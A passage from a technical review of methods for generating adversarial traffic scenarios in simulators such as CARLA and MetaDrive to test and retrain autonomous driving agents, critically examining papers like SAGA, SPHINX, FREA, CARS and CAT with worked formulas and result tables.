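Later gradient searches closely resemble KING. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same kind of ordinary CARLA scenario, changes the same steering and acceleration values through the same bicycle model, and stops at the first collision. It uses the agent's response to each version to guide the next change. The main difference from KING is an extra term in the objective for the gap in speed between the agent's car and an adversary. As printed, the formula adds this gap to an objective that the search minimises, which would favour gentle collisions over violent ones.

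SAGA's reported gain over KING is 2 percent. With one adversary, SAGA found a collision on 86.25 percent of the 80 routes, the same rate Hanselmann and colleagues had published for KING. With four adversaries, SAGA's best setting reached 80 percent, one route more than KING's published 78.75 percent.

The evidence for greater variety is mixed too. SAGA produced nine of ten collision types and KING seven, but 52 percent of SAGA's collisions were of one type, side impacts on curved roads. The paper also reports entropy, a measure of how evenly the collisions are spread over the types, as 2.84 bits. With 52 percent in one of ten types, the entropy can't be higher than about 2.52 bits, so either the two figures use different groupings or one of them is wrong.

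TransFuser++ isn't differentiable from end to end, so SAGA replaces some operations with smooth ones that have similar outputs and estimates other gradients by finite differences. The finite differences require some of the extra runs that gradients were supposed to avoid. The paper recommends the scenarios as training data but reports no retraining, so the effect of retraining on an agent's safety is unknown.

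### Steering a diffusion model

Many newer generators use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to recorded paths. To generate a new path, a diffusion model starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step. Guidance also nudges the path at each step in the direction that lowers a chosen objective function, which can make the path more dangerous while keeping it similar to recorded driving.

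Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, describe a generator of this kind. Its input is the map, the recent movements of the traffic and one vehicle that a person has picked as the adversary. The program changes only that vehicle's future positions. To make it cut in, for example, the cost is

$$E = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{\tau} \delta(k)^2$$

where δ(k) is the adversary's sideways distance from the centre of the agent's lane at step k of its planned path, and τ is the number of steps. Other costs make it brake, stay on the road or approach the agent's car. The last of these originally sent the adversary straight at the car's current position, which often caused abrupt or unavoidable crashes. The researchers changed the target to where the car would be a little later.

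The agent can be any planner because no gradient passes through it. The adversary adapts to the position of the agent's car during a run, but how earlier runs ended doesn't influence its manoeuvre in the next scenario.

Pal and colleagues tested two planners on 25 scenes in which the adversary combined a cut-in with braking. At-fault collisions rose from 4 percent to 23 percent for one planner and 26 percent for the other, a difference between the planners of less than one scene. Their overall driving scores differed more clearly. The score of the planner that did better in normal traffic fell from 84.7 to 54.0, and the other's fell from 80.5 to 67.3. In the scenes the researchers examined closely, both planners relied on braking and neither tried to steer around the danger. The researchers chose the scenes by hand, which they acknowledge could have introduced bias. They didn't retrain either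 planner.

The main obstacle to using diffusion inside a training loop is time. Pal and colleagues use 20 denoising steps. If the adversary replans ten times a second for 15 seconds, one run needs at least 3,000 passes through the network, before counting the extra work of guidance. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, considered diffusion too expensive for generating scenarios during training. They fine-tuned two copies of a model that predicts vehicle paths, one to favour aggressive driving and the other realistic driving. Averaging the weights of the two copies gives a generator anywhere in between:

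$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

A training program can therefore raise λ as the agent improves, without training a new generator.

Another solution is to generate each path in a single pass, as *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, June 2026) does. This cuts the 3,000 passes in the example above to 150. The program picks the vehicles with the shortest times to collision, then directly adjusts their finished sequences of acceleration and turning. This also avoids the small errors that build up over many guided steps and can make cars jitter or drift off the road. The researchers built *RiskFlow* for testing, but its speed would matter even more in training.

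### SPHINX: diagnosing the agent before generating

The generator can determine from a collision that the agent failed, but not why. Two crashes with the same score may have different causes. For example, the agent may have overlooked a car in one, and seen the car but hesitated in the other. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause first.

SPHINX needs access to the agent's network and a record of its driving. For each camera frame, it computes which parts of the image most influenced the agent's decision and how much of that influence lay outside the relevant parts of the road. It also measures how uncertain the agent was and how abruptly its commands changed. SPHINX uses a weighted sum of these three measures to choose which moments to examine. A vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, then labels the driving as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable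 and describes what went wrong.

From that description, a language model plans a new scenario, which can change the road, other vehicles, timing and conditions. A separate program turns the plan into simulator code. Since the code and the simulator aren't differentiable, SPHINX can't follow a gradient. It generates candidates, then repairs or rejects any that fail to run, violate physics or traffic laws, or no longer provoke the diagnosed failure. The agent's past performance gives this generator more detailed guidance than a crash or a distance can.

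Do and colleagues retrained four agents on the scenarios. The table gives the average share of test scenarios each agent completed without an infraction, before retraining and after retraining with SPHINX or one of two other generators based on language models.

| Agent | Before | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
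| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

These gains are large, but the test favours the methods being compared. The researchers built the test set from scenarios produced by the three generators, and they don't say whether they kept those scenarios out of training. They also report no results for ordinary driving, where training on emergencies might have made the agent worse. One of the five types of test scenario has a car driving the wrong way, which SPHINX's own traffic-rule check is meant to exclude.

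Do and colleagues credit the diagnosis for SPHINX's lead. This is plausible but untested, because the three generators also differ in other ways. The best support comes from 13 frames of one drive, in which covering the image regions that SPHINX had marked as important changed the agent's steering, while covering random patches barely changed it. The marked regions therefore influenced the agent, at least in that drive. Retraining with a version of SPHINX that lacks only the diagnosis would show how much the diagnosis contributes.

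### VILTA: editing paths during training

*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, puts a vision-language model inside the training loop. The agent trains by reinforcement learning in CARLA among 20 other vehicles. When one of them comes near, a fixed table assigns it a dangerous manoeuvre based on its position: a car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, a car on the left cuts in, and an oncoming car may make a U-turn.

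The program first predicts a normal path for that vehicle. It then gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the path, the manoeuvre and an overhead view of the scene, and the model returns an edited path as a list of coordinates. A car might not be able to follow this path, so the program smooths it, blends it with the normal path and has a simulated controller drive the resulting path.

Chen and colleagues trained the VILTA agent in one CARLA town and tested it in three. It crashed in an average of 34 percent of runs across the towns when VILTA had made the traffic dangerous. An agent trained with CAT, which picks the most dangerous of several predicted paths for a nearby vehicle, crashed in 57 percent, and one trained with VLM-RL, which uses a vision-language model only to calculate rewards, crashed in 48 percent. VILTA's agent had the advantage of training against the same kind of traffic. In normal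 traffic the crash rates were closer, at 21 percent for VILTA, 29 percent for CAT and 25 percent for VLM-RL, but the CAT agent had about a third as many collisions per kilometre as VILTA's.

It is also uncertain whether editing a path works better than generating one from scratch. In hazardous traffic in the training town, the crash rate was 50 percent with editing and 53 percent without, a smaller difference than the variation between repeated training runs. The proportion of hazardous scenarios mattered more. The agent crashed in 50 percent of hazardous runs when trained with one hazardous scenario for every two normal ones, as in the main comparison, but in only 27 percent when trained with one for every four.

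The choice of manoeuvre does not depend on the agent's past performance. An agent that has mastered cut-ins but still crashes when an oncoming car turns across its path gets no extra practice with U-turns. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed rules with a learned way of finding threats. A simpler first step would be to count the agent's crashes for each manoeuvre and favour those that cause more crashes.

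## Keeping the scenarios realistic and the failures avoidable

Most of the searches described so far reward the generator for crashes or near misses. The easiest way to cause a crash is often a manoeuvre that no driver would make or that no driver could escape. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from searches that reward only danger, including cars that collide rear to rear. Nie and colleagues mention cars that spin on the spot or make physically impossible turns to intercept the agent.

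Engineers need to ask three separate questions about a generated crash: whether it could happen on a real road, whether any driver could have avoided it, and whether the agent drove worse than a careful driver would have. A lorry that runs a red light from behind a building is realistic, but the crash may be unavoidable. A car that slides sideways towards the agent from 100 metres away is easy to avoid, but this couldn't happen on a real road. If a car cuts in illegally but leaves the agent three seconds to brake, an agent that hits it still drove worse than a careful driver would have.

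### Limits, penalties and likelihood

The simplest way to keep scenarios realistic is to cap what adversaries can do. Ghodsi and colleagues capped their adversaries' steering and acceleration at three settings and ran 210 scenarios with each. The loosest caps led to 107 crashes, and halving both reduced this to 75. Keeping the loosest steering cap but cutting the acceleration cap to an eighth of its loosest value led to 26. Tighter caps therefore give fewer failures for the same amount of simulation.

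A cap applies to each moment separately, so it can't rule out a strange sequence of permitted movements. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) also capped steering and acceleration in *FREA*, but one of their adversaries missed the agent's car and then reversed to try again. Another crossed a solid yellow line, which the researchers attribute to the adversaries having no map information.

A penalty in the search objective can discourage such behaviour without banning it. Hao and colleagues first trained a network to imitate drivers recorded on American motorways and city streets. They then trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, with a reward that in outline is

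$$R = R_{\text{danger}} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(G(a \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{adv}}(a \mid x)\big)$$

Here G is the probability that the imitation network takes action a in situation x, and π_adv is the corresponding probability for the adversary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for unnatural driving. If a crash earns a reward of 100 and the absurd swerve that causes it carries a penalty of 30, the adversary will still swerve, so the result depends heavily on β.

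The generator can also choose among paths that a learned traffic model considers possible. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, use a rule from CAT, which scores each predicted path τ for a nearby car by

$$P(\tau \mid \text{traffic so far}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \tau, \pi)$$

Suppose the other car stays in its lane with probability 0.3, and the agent then crashes 1 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.003. A sharp cut-in with probability 0.05 and a 60 percent chance of a crash scores 0.03. A swerve into the agent's door has a 95 percent chance of a crash but a probability of only 0.001, so it scores about 0.001. The generator picks the cut-in because it has the highest score.

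This rule relies on the traffic model's estimates of rare behaviour, for which the model has the least data. And as Mei and colleagues point out, a path can make sense for the other driver and still leave the agent no way to avoid failure.

### A pedestrian who decides like a person

Engineers can use a simulated road user that behaves like a person and let the generator change only the circumstances, instead of judging behaviour after generating it. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) did this with COMMOTIONS, a cognitive model of how people cross roads. It simulates imperfect perception, decision-making and walking. Different settings represent different individuals, and the same individual may decide differently on another occasion.

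They compared it with CARLA's built-in pedestrian, which walks to a destination and reacts only to things very close by. A car approached a zebra crossing at 30 kilometres per hour. The pedestrian appeared two metres from the kerb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. Either CARLA's simple rule-based controller or the full Autoware system drove the car. They ran each combination of pedestrian, controller and arrival time 20 times.

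The cognitive pedestrian never collided with the car, while the built-in one did so repeatedly, mostly when the car's time to arrival was 10 or 14 seconds. The cognitive pedestrian crossed ahead of the car in about 10 percent of runs at 6 seconds and nearly all runs at 18, as one would expect from people. The built-in pedestrian showed no clear trend. With CARLA's controller and 6 seconds to arrival, the car braked hard in more than 80 percent of runs with the built-in pedestrian and fewer than 20 percent with the cognitive one. Some of the "failures" found with the built-in pedestrian may therefore be due more to the pedestrian's behavior than to the car's.

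Wang and colleagues then used Bayesian optimisation to search for dangerous encounters. For each of 100 simulated individuals, it tried 60 arrival times, looking for the smallest time gap between the pedestrian and the car passing the point where their paths cross. Only eight individuals ever had a gap below 1.5 seconds in the 6,000 runs, and even they did not have one every time. The drawback of realism here is that risky cases take many runs to find.

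Finally, they tuned the distance at which CARLA's controller starts an emergency stop. They required every gap to be at least 1.5 seconds and all braking to stay below 2.5 m/s², and minimised lost time within those limits. The table shows results for the 100 individuals, each at their riskiest arrival time.

| Braking distance tuned on | Smallest gap | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
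|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| The eight risky cases | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Eight random cases | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |

Tuning on an exaggerated rule-based jaywalker instead raised the time lost to 0.25 seconds, because the car braked too early.

Tuning on the risky cases gave the safest worst-case result, but the test included the same eight cases, which biased the comparison in their favour. Tuning on random cases did slightly better on hard braking and lost time. The study shows that a generator can find dangerous situations without absurd behaviour, but it provides little evidence about training a whole policy because it used only one pedestrian, one car and one tuned number. The search changes the scenario step by step, but it doesn't stop at a threshold, and the researchers tuned the controller only once.

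### What makes a scenario solvable

Mei and colleagues turn the idea of a solvable scenario into a formula. A scenario s is solvable if

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, s) \ge \delta$$

where δ is the safety level that the best possible policy must reach. Take the earlier reward of 1 per metre and −100 for a collision, on a route of 100 metres, with δ at 80. A car that never sets off scores 0, so standing still doesn't count as a solution. But J is an average. A policy that completes the route in nine runs out of ten and crashes after 60 metres in the tenth scores 86, so the scenario counts as solvable even if no policy can do better.

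The definition is also generous because it allows a different policy for each scenario. Suppose a car on the left swerves at the agent without warning. A policy that happens to brake two seconds beforehand solves the scenario. An ordinary agent can't know when to brake, so it would have to drive more cautiously all the time to avoid the crash.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, because five steering positions and five levels of acceleration or braking, chosen ten times a second for eight seconds, allow about 10¹¹² sequences of commands. Finding the best policy by training is also impractical, because it would mean solving the whole training problem again for every new scenario.

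### Counting the ways out

If the other road users' movements are fixed, a program can search for an escape without trying every sequence of moves separately. Ghodsi and colleagues divide the road into half-metre cells and time into half-second steps. The program works out every state the car could reach in the next step, given its position, speed and heading, and deletes those that are off the road or in a collision. It then repeats this from each remaining state. Paths that arrive at the same state merge, which keeps the computation manageable. If any state remains at the end, the crash was avoidable.

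By this test, an ideal driver could have avoided more than 90 percent of the generated crashes by acting about two seconds before impact. But the ideal driver knows where every car will go. As in log replay, the attackers also can't react to the agent's car.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, use a quicker estimate based on the limits of braking and steering. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the basic braking distance is

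$$d = \frac{v_r^2}{2a_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}$$

where v and a are speed and maximum braking, r is the rear car and f the front one. If the rear car drives at 20 metres per second, the front car at 10, and both can brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 18.75 metres. With only 15 metres, it can't rely on its brakes if the front car stops as hard as possible. But at the current speeds it has 1.5 seconds before impact, and moving sideways at 4 m/s² would shift it 4.5 metres, which is more than a car's width. The crash is avoidable if the next lane is free, which a comparison of just these two cars can't establish.

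ScenePilot trains an adversary to find crashes that are physically avoidable but that the agent fails to avoid.

### Letting an expert try

Another test is to have a very good controller drive the scenario. Similarly, KING discarded scenarios in which its expert found no way to avoid a collision, and STRIVE discarded those in which its second search found none. Mei and colleagues' expert reads the exact future positions of all other vehicles from the simulator. If it predicts a collision in front or from the side, it brakes as hard as it can. If a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates. A scenario passes if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85 percent of the route.

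If the expert passes this test, an ordinary agent still might not have coped, because the expert may start braking for a swerve before there is anything to see. The expert's failure doesn't prove that the scenario is impossible either, because this expert steers only to follow its lane and so fails whenever swerving is the only escape.

The test is still useful for correcting a generator. Mei and colleagues took pairs of predicted paths for the same car, one that the expert survived and one that it didn't, and adjusted the generator's weights to make the first more likely and the second less so. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4 percent to 0.1 percent. The average minimum time to collision stayed at 0.58 seconds, so the scenarios remained about as tight. However, they used the same expert to label the training pairs and to count the unsolvable paths afterward.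 The totals also match 32 paths for each of their 480 base scenarios, which suggests that the count included scenarios used for the adjustment.

### FREA: learning where escape is still possible

FREA estimates avoidability at every moment of a run instead of once per scenario. It uses a function of the current traffic situation x:

$$V(x) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t} h(x_t)$$

The function h is −1 when the nearest vehicle is more than 10 centimetres away and 18 when it is closer. The maximum is the value of h at the worst moment of the drive, and the minimum selects the policy that makes this value lowest. V is therefore negative if at least one policy keeps the car more than 10 centimetres from every vehicle throughout the drive, and positive if none does. The largest feasible region is the set of all situations from which escape is still possible.

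Chen and colleagues trained a network to estimate V from 300,000 recorded interactions. Two driving agents each supplied 100,000 from normal traffic, and one of them supplied another 100,000 while under attack. The training gives more weight to the safest outcomes in the data, so the network approximates what the best policy could do without the researchers having to find that policy.

The adversaries are then trained by reinforcement learning. Each is rewarded for reaching a point on the agent's route, not for hitting the agent. Whenever the agent's car is outside the feasible region or about to leave it, this reward is dropped and the adversary is trained to give the car room again.

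| Adversaries | Crash rate, town 1 | Crash rate, town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No feasibility limit | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Fixed penalty for leaving the region | 11.3% | 24.3% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.7% |

All three rows use the same driving agent. Every crash becomes unavoidable at some moment, so even a good generator can't bring the share of hopeless moments to zero. The timing of that moment matters, because a later one gives the agent longer to act. Without a limit, it came when the two cars were 10.6 metres apart in the first town and 12.4 in the second. With FREA, it came later, at 6.3 and 4.9 metres. But these distances come from FREA's own estimate of V, so they aren't an independent check.

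A crash rate of 5 percent also means about 20 runs for each crash. FREA has no failure threshold based on time to collision, but adding one would probably make it work better in the training loop, because FREA still produces many near misses.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate changes noticeably with the training settings, and they attribute this to too little data. Ruan and colleagues object that the region depends on the controller, so FREA may classify a situation as hopeless when a better driver could still escape. FREA uses data from two agents to reduce this problem, but the objection is still fair where neither agent tried the manoeuvre that would have worked.

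### CARS: comparing the agent with a careful driver

An agent may not be to blame for a crash it could have avoided, since avoiding it may take superhuman reactions or knowledge of the future. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a system, CARS, that attributes a crash to the agent if a careful human driver would have avoided it. This is different from legal fault, because the other driver may have broken the law.

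CARS updates its choice of adversary car ten times a second. A classifier gives each nearby car a score based on 13 measurements, such as its distance, closing speed and heading. A new car takes over only after it has had the highest score for five steps in a row, so a momentary change doesn't cause a switch. The adversary changed in 12 to 16 percent of runs. A diffusion model controls the chosen car. It was trained on recorded traffic and adjusted with reinforcement learning to make the car approach and hit the agent.

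To decide whether a crash is attributable to the agent, the program replays it with both cars on their original paths, but lets a braking model slow the agent's car. The model is based on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. It reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s². If the model avoids the crash, the agent should have avoided it too. Xiao and colleagues describe CARS as aiming for attributable crashes, but the adversary's reward has no term for attributability, which is checked only afterwards.

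| Generator | Crashes attributable to the agent | Time steps beyond physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim (steers a diffusion model) | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT (rule-based interception) | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

CARS's figure is based on 408 crashes, but SafeSim's on only about 29. Under two other models of safe driving, 79.7 and 97.1 percent of CARS's crashes were attributable to the agent. All three models agreed on 73.8 percent, and only 2.2 percent were unavoidable under all three. Without retraining, the adversary achieved 76.4 percent on Chinese motorways and 57.5 percent at German roundabouts.

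The braking model never steers, which probably explains part of the drop at roundabouts. This may also help explain STRIVE's low figure, since STRIVE's own search allowed steering and found a way to avoid most of its crashes. Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7 percent is therefore a lower bound on the share of crashes that were avoidable. That holds only if the adversary would have kept to its path. In the original run it was steering towards the agent's car, but in the replay it can't adjust its path, so the agent's car may avoid the crash just by arriving later.

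CARS is a testing method that adapts the adversary during each run, but it doesn't search up to a failure threshold or retrain the agent.

### The case for keeping some unavoidable crashes

Real drivers sometimes cause crashes that nobody else can avoid. An agent trained without any such crashes may not learn to reduce its speed before an impact, or to keep enough distance that the situation never arises.

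Suppose a pedestrian steps out 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at 7.2 metres per second. The collision is still serious, but it has about half the energy of one at full speed. If the penalty rises with impact speed, the agent can learn to brake even when it can't stop in time. Mei and colleagues argue that an unavoidable crash teaches nothing because the agent receives the same large penalty whatever it does. This is true if every collision carries the same 100-point penalty.

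As in the example with the parked vans, the agent can learn to avoid the situation only if the scenario starts early enough. Starting scenarios earlier may therefore be better than discarding them.

The most direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained three agents by reinforcement learning: one in normal traffic, one against adversaries with no feasibility limit, and one against FREA.

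| Trained in | Normal traffic, towns 1 and 2 | FREA traffic, towns 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 11%, 39% | 39%, 79% |
| Unlimited attacks | 17%, 40% | 36%, 79% |
| FREA | 3%, 40% | 31%, 73% |

The figures are crash rates, which don't measure how hard the agents hit things. Training on unlimited attacks helped slightly in one of the four tests and made the agent worse in another, so these attacks were poor training material here. The FREA agent did best in three tests, though two of those used the kind of traffic it had trained in. None of the tests included unlimited attacks, where training on them would be most likely to help.

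Ruan and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They fine-tuned an agent separately on scenarios from ScenePilot and from ChatScene, whose scenarios broke physical limits more often. On routes held out from training, the crash rate fell from 85.4 percent to 7.2 percent with ScenePilot and 13.4 percent with ChatScene. ScenePilot's lead came mostly from lane changes and left turns, but ChatScene did better with obstacles. The two generators differ in too many ways to attribute ScenePilot's lead to avoidability alone.

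This evidence supports training mainly on avoidable scenarios. Neither experiment tested whether adding a small share of unavoidable ones, with a penalty based on impact speed, would help.

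## Training the policy on the failures

Finding an avoidable crash makes an agent safer only once training changes how the agent drives. How training uses a stored failure depends on the kind of agent.

### From a stored failure to a changed policy

In reinforcement learning, the agent drives the hard scenario many times, with small random variations in its actions, and the training algorithm compares the results. Suppose the policy brakes in time in one run out of ten and completes the route, for a return of 100. In the other nine runs it crashes after 60 metres, for a return of −40. The average return is −26, so the successful run scores 126 points above average, and the algorithm makes braking in time more likely. If the policy never brakes in time, every run returns −40 and the algorithm has no better action to reinforce.

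An agent that learns by imitation can't improve just by crashing repeatedly, because it is trained to copy an expert's actions and the training doesn't score the results. It first needs an example of a good response, which can come from a person, a program like KING's expert or, as in AdvSim, the driver in the original recording.

Human demonstrations are expensive, and the agent doesn't need them for most of a drive. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the agent estimates how dangerous the next few moments are, and an expert intervenes when this "fear" signal crosses a threshold. A second signal, for curiosity, adjusts the threshold. The paper presents this as a way to reduce risk during training, not as a guarantee of safety.

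If the agent follows hand-written rules, engineers change the rules or their settings, as in STRIVE's planner tuning. They can usually predict the effect. Increasing the minimum gap, for example, changes how the car drives whenever it follows another car. Retraining a network changes thousands of weights at once, and the effect on other scenarios is much harder to predict.

Engineers can use hard scenarios to fine-tune an existing network, as in KING and ScenePilot, or to train a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning takes fewer runs because the policy can already drive, but it can damage skills that the new scenarios don't exercise. A new policy crashes constantly in ordinary traffic, so it has plenty to learn there before it needs generated scenarios.

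### How much of each batch should be hard

One protection is to train on a mixture of hard and ordinary scenarios. If w is the share of hard ones in each batch, training raises the weighted average

$$J_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,J_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,J_{\text{hard}}$$

The choice of w can decide which driving style the agent learns. Suppose each run has a time limit, so slower driving earns less, and three possible policies have these average returns:

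| Policy | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −40 |
| Careful | 95 | 80 |
| Crawling | 70 | 90 |

When the batch has no hard scenarios, the fast policy has the highest average. The careful policy overtakes it when more than 4 percent of the batch is hard, and the crawling policy is best above about 71 percent. The agent therefore learns to drive recklessly if the batch has too few hard scenarios, and to crawl everywhere if it has too many.

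Using the proportions found in real traffic wouldn't solve this, because rare failures barely change an average. If one scenario in 10,000 is hard, engineers would have to raise the penalty for a crash from 100 to about 50,000 before the careful policy scored higher. Raising the share of hard scenarios similarly favors the careful policy, and it also gives the agent far more practice with them.

The results for VILTA and KING also suggest that training on a larger share of hard scenarios does not always produce a better agent. VILTA's agent crashed less in hazardous traffic when fewer of its training scenarios were hazardous, and KING's agent completed more of its routes when its training included ordinary driving.

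### CAT: a new attack for every run

Many later papers compare their methods with *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), short for closed-loop adversarial training. *CAT* trained agents in MetaDrive on 500 recorded Waymo scenarios with complicated interactions between vehicles. The program keeps the first second of each nine-second scenario and replaces one other vehicle's path for the remaining eight. This adversary is a vehicle that the recordings already label as relevant to the car's driving.

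Each training run starts with a randomly chosen recording. DenseTNT, a network that predicts vehicle movements, proposes 32 paths for the adversary and gives each a probability. As described earlier, the program scores each path by its probability times the chance of a crash. It estimates that chance from the agent's last five drives in the same scenario, which gives path i the score

$$\text{score}(i) = p_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} q_j\, c_{ij}$$

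Here p_i is the probability of path i, and q_j is how likely the policy was to drive as it did on drive j. If the two vehicles would overlap, c_ij is 0.99^k, where k is the first time step of overlap. Otherwise it is 0. Later collisions count for less because predictions become less reliable further ahead.

Suppose one path has a probability of 0.10 and would hit the agent's car in two of the five drives, both at step 20. Each drive has a weight of 0.2, so the path's score is 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.82, or 0.033. Another path has a probability of 0.04 and would hit the car in all five drives at step 40, for a score of 0.027. The program chooses the first path. If it had kept only the latest drive, and the first path missed the car in that drive, it would have chosen the second.

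The simulator then replays the chosen path while the agent drives. The training algorithm updates the policy, and the new drive replaces the oldest of the five. CAT trains on the run whether or not the agent crashed, and the next run uses another randomly chosen recording. CAT retrains the agent continually, but it doesn't make a scenario harder in small steps, keep searching until performance falls below a threshold, or store failures to reuse. A recording may lead to a different attack the next time, so the agent can't just memorise one dangerous path, but it also may not get another try at the one it failed on.

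CAT is fast enough to do this for every run. Using five past drives, it generated an attack in 3.3 seconds, compared with 153 for STRIVE in the same tests. At those speeds, ten thousand attacks would take about nine hours with CAT and almost 18 days with STRIVE. CAT caused crashes at least as often, in 86 percent of 100 test scenarios against a simple rule-based driver, compared with 82 percent for STRIVE. With only one past drive, CAT took 0.7 seconds but caused crashes in only 71 percent of scenarios.

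Zhang and colleagues trained agents from scratch on 400 of the recordings and tested them on the other 100. The agents drove using simulated lidar and learned with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. TD3 trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each action, and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns.

The researchers compared CAT with ordinary log replay and two other kinds of attack. In one, the attacks were fixed before training and aimed at the recorded driver's path. In the other, a rule bent the adversary's path through points on the agent's route. For the test with attacks, CAT generated new attacks against each trained agent.

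| Trained on | Replayed traffic: route completion | Replayed traffic: crash rate | New attacks: route completion | New attacks: crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 72.91% | 19.89% | 63.48% | 43.33% |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.42% | 15.61% | 56.68% | 30.31% |
| Attacks fixed in advance | 68.89% | 17.15% | 63.48% | 36.96% |
| CAT | 72.47% | 13.43% | 67.62% | 28.15% |

Attacks fixed in advance reduced crashes less than half as much as CAT did on both tests. This supports generating new attacks as the policy changes, but the fixed attacks also targeted a human's path instead of the agent's, and there was only one per recording, while CAT could produce many. A large set of attacks generated once against a half-trained agent might have come closer to CAT's result. Researchers would have to match the number and target of the attacks to isolate the benefit of updating them.

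Training on rule-based attacks lowered both the agent's crash rate and its route completion. Dividing crash rate by route completion gives a rough number of crashes per 100 full routes driven. In replayed traffic, this is 27.3 after training on log replay, 25.0 after rule-based attacks and 18.5 after CAT. The agent trained on rule-based attacks therefore crashed less mostly because it drove less. Zhang and colleagues describe its policy as too conservative, though caution is a sensible response to training in which another car always heads for the agent's route.

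CAT's test has the advantage of aiming attacks at each agent's own driving, but it still favours the agent that trained with the same generator. None of the agents drove especially well. Even without attacks, they covered less than three quarters of the route on average. Some of the crashes in replayed traffic probably happened because recorded cars can't react to the agent. The rule-based driver crashed in 34 percent of the unaltered test recordings.

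The reward may also have limited the improvement. The paper describes MetaDrive's default settings, in which the agent gains 1 point per metre of progress, loses 1 for hitting a vehicle and loses 10 for leaving the road. If a collision also ends the run, an agent that hits a car 5 metres before the destination loses 6 points, including the 5 it would have gained by finishing, while an agent that leaves the road there loses 15. The agent then has little reason to give up progress to avoid a late collision.

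### The game between generator and agent

When the generator and the agent both learn, each changes the problem the other is trying to solve. In a simultaneous game, both update at once and each treats the other's current behaviour as fixed, so they can cycle without either improving.

Suppose x is how far the agent keeps to the left of its lane and y is how far the adversary keeps to the right. Negative values mean the opposite side. The agent's return is xy, so it does well when the two are on opposite sides. The agent follows its gradient to raise the return, and the adversary follows its own to lower it:

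$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\,y \qquad\qquad y_{\text{new}} = y - \eta\,x$$

If the adversary is on the right, the agent moves left. The adversary then moves left too, and the agent starts moving back to the right. Each round multiplies their combined distance from the centre, √(x² + y²), by √(1 + η²). With a step size η of 0.1, the distance grows by 64 percent in 100 rounds, so the swerves get wider.

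*Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead makes the driving agent a leader and the adversaries its followers. The agent's update allows for how the adversaries will respond, while the adversaries respond to the agent's current policy. The name comes from an economic model of competition in which one firm commits to a decision first.

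In the example, suppose the adversary receives a penalty of y²/2 for extreme positions. Its best response to any x is then y = −x. An agent that treats y as fixed moves in the direction y, but one that accounts for this response moves in the direction y − x. The extra −x term pulls the agent towards the centre and damps the circling. Niu and colleagues calculate the same kind of correction for the weights of a neural network.

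They also added the agent's expected return, with a small weight, to the adversaries' training objective, which discourages impossibly hard attacks. They allowed the agent to update more often than the adversaries so that it has time to adapt.

The experiments simulated a German motorway with one agent and either one or five adversaries, starting from recorded traffic positions. The researchers first trained every agent to drive in ordinary simulated traffic, then continued training them with different kinds of game. The table gives the results with five adversaries. The Stackelberg results come from the setting in which the agent updated five times for each adversary update.

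| Further training | Crash rate in ordinary traffic | Crash rate against its own adversaries | Runs in which those adversaries hit each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None against adversaries | 12.4% | – | – |
| Simultaneous game | 57.0% | 6.5% | 93.6% |
| Agent and adversaries take turns | 61.5% | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| Adversaries lead | 80.3% | 24.9% | 71.2% |
| Stackelberg model: agent leads | 15.7% | 13.4% | 68.6% |

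In ordinary traffic, the agents from the simultaneous and turn-taking games crashed more than four times as often as one that had never played the game. They appear to be the safest against their own adversaries because those adversaries nearly always hit each other first, which ended the run before the agent had much chance to crash.

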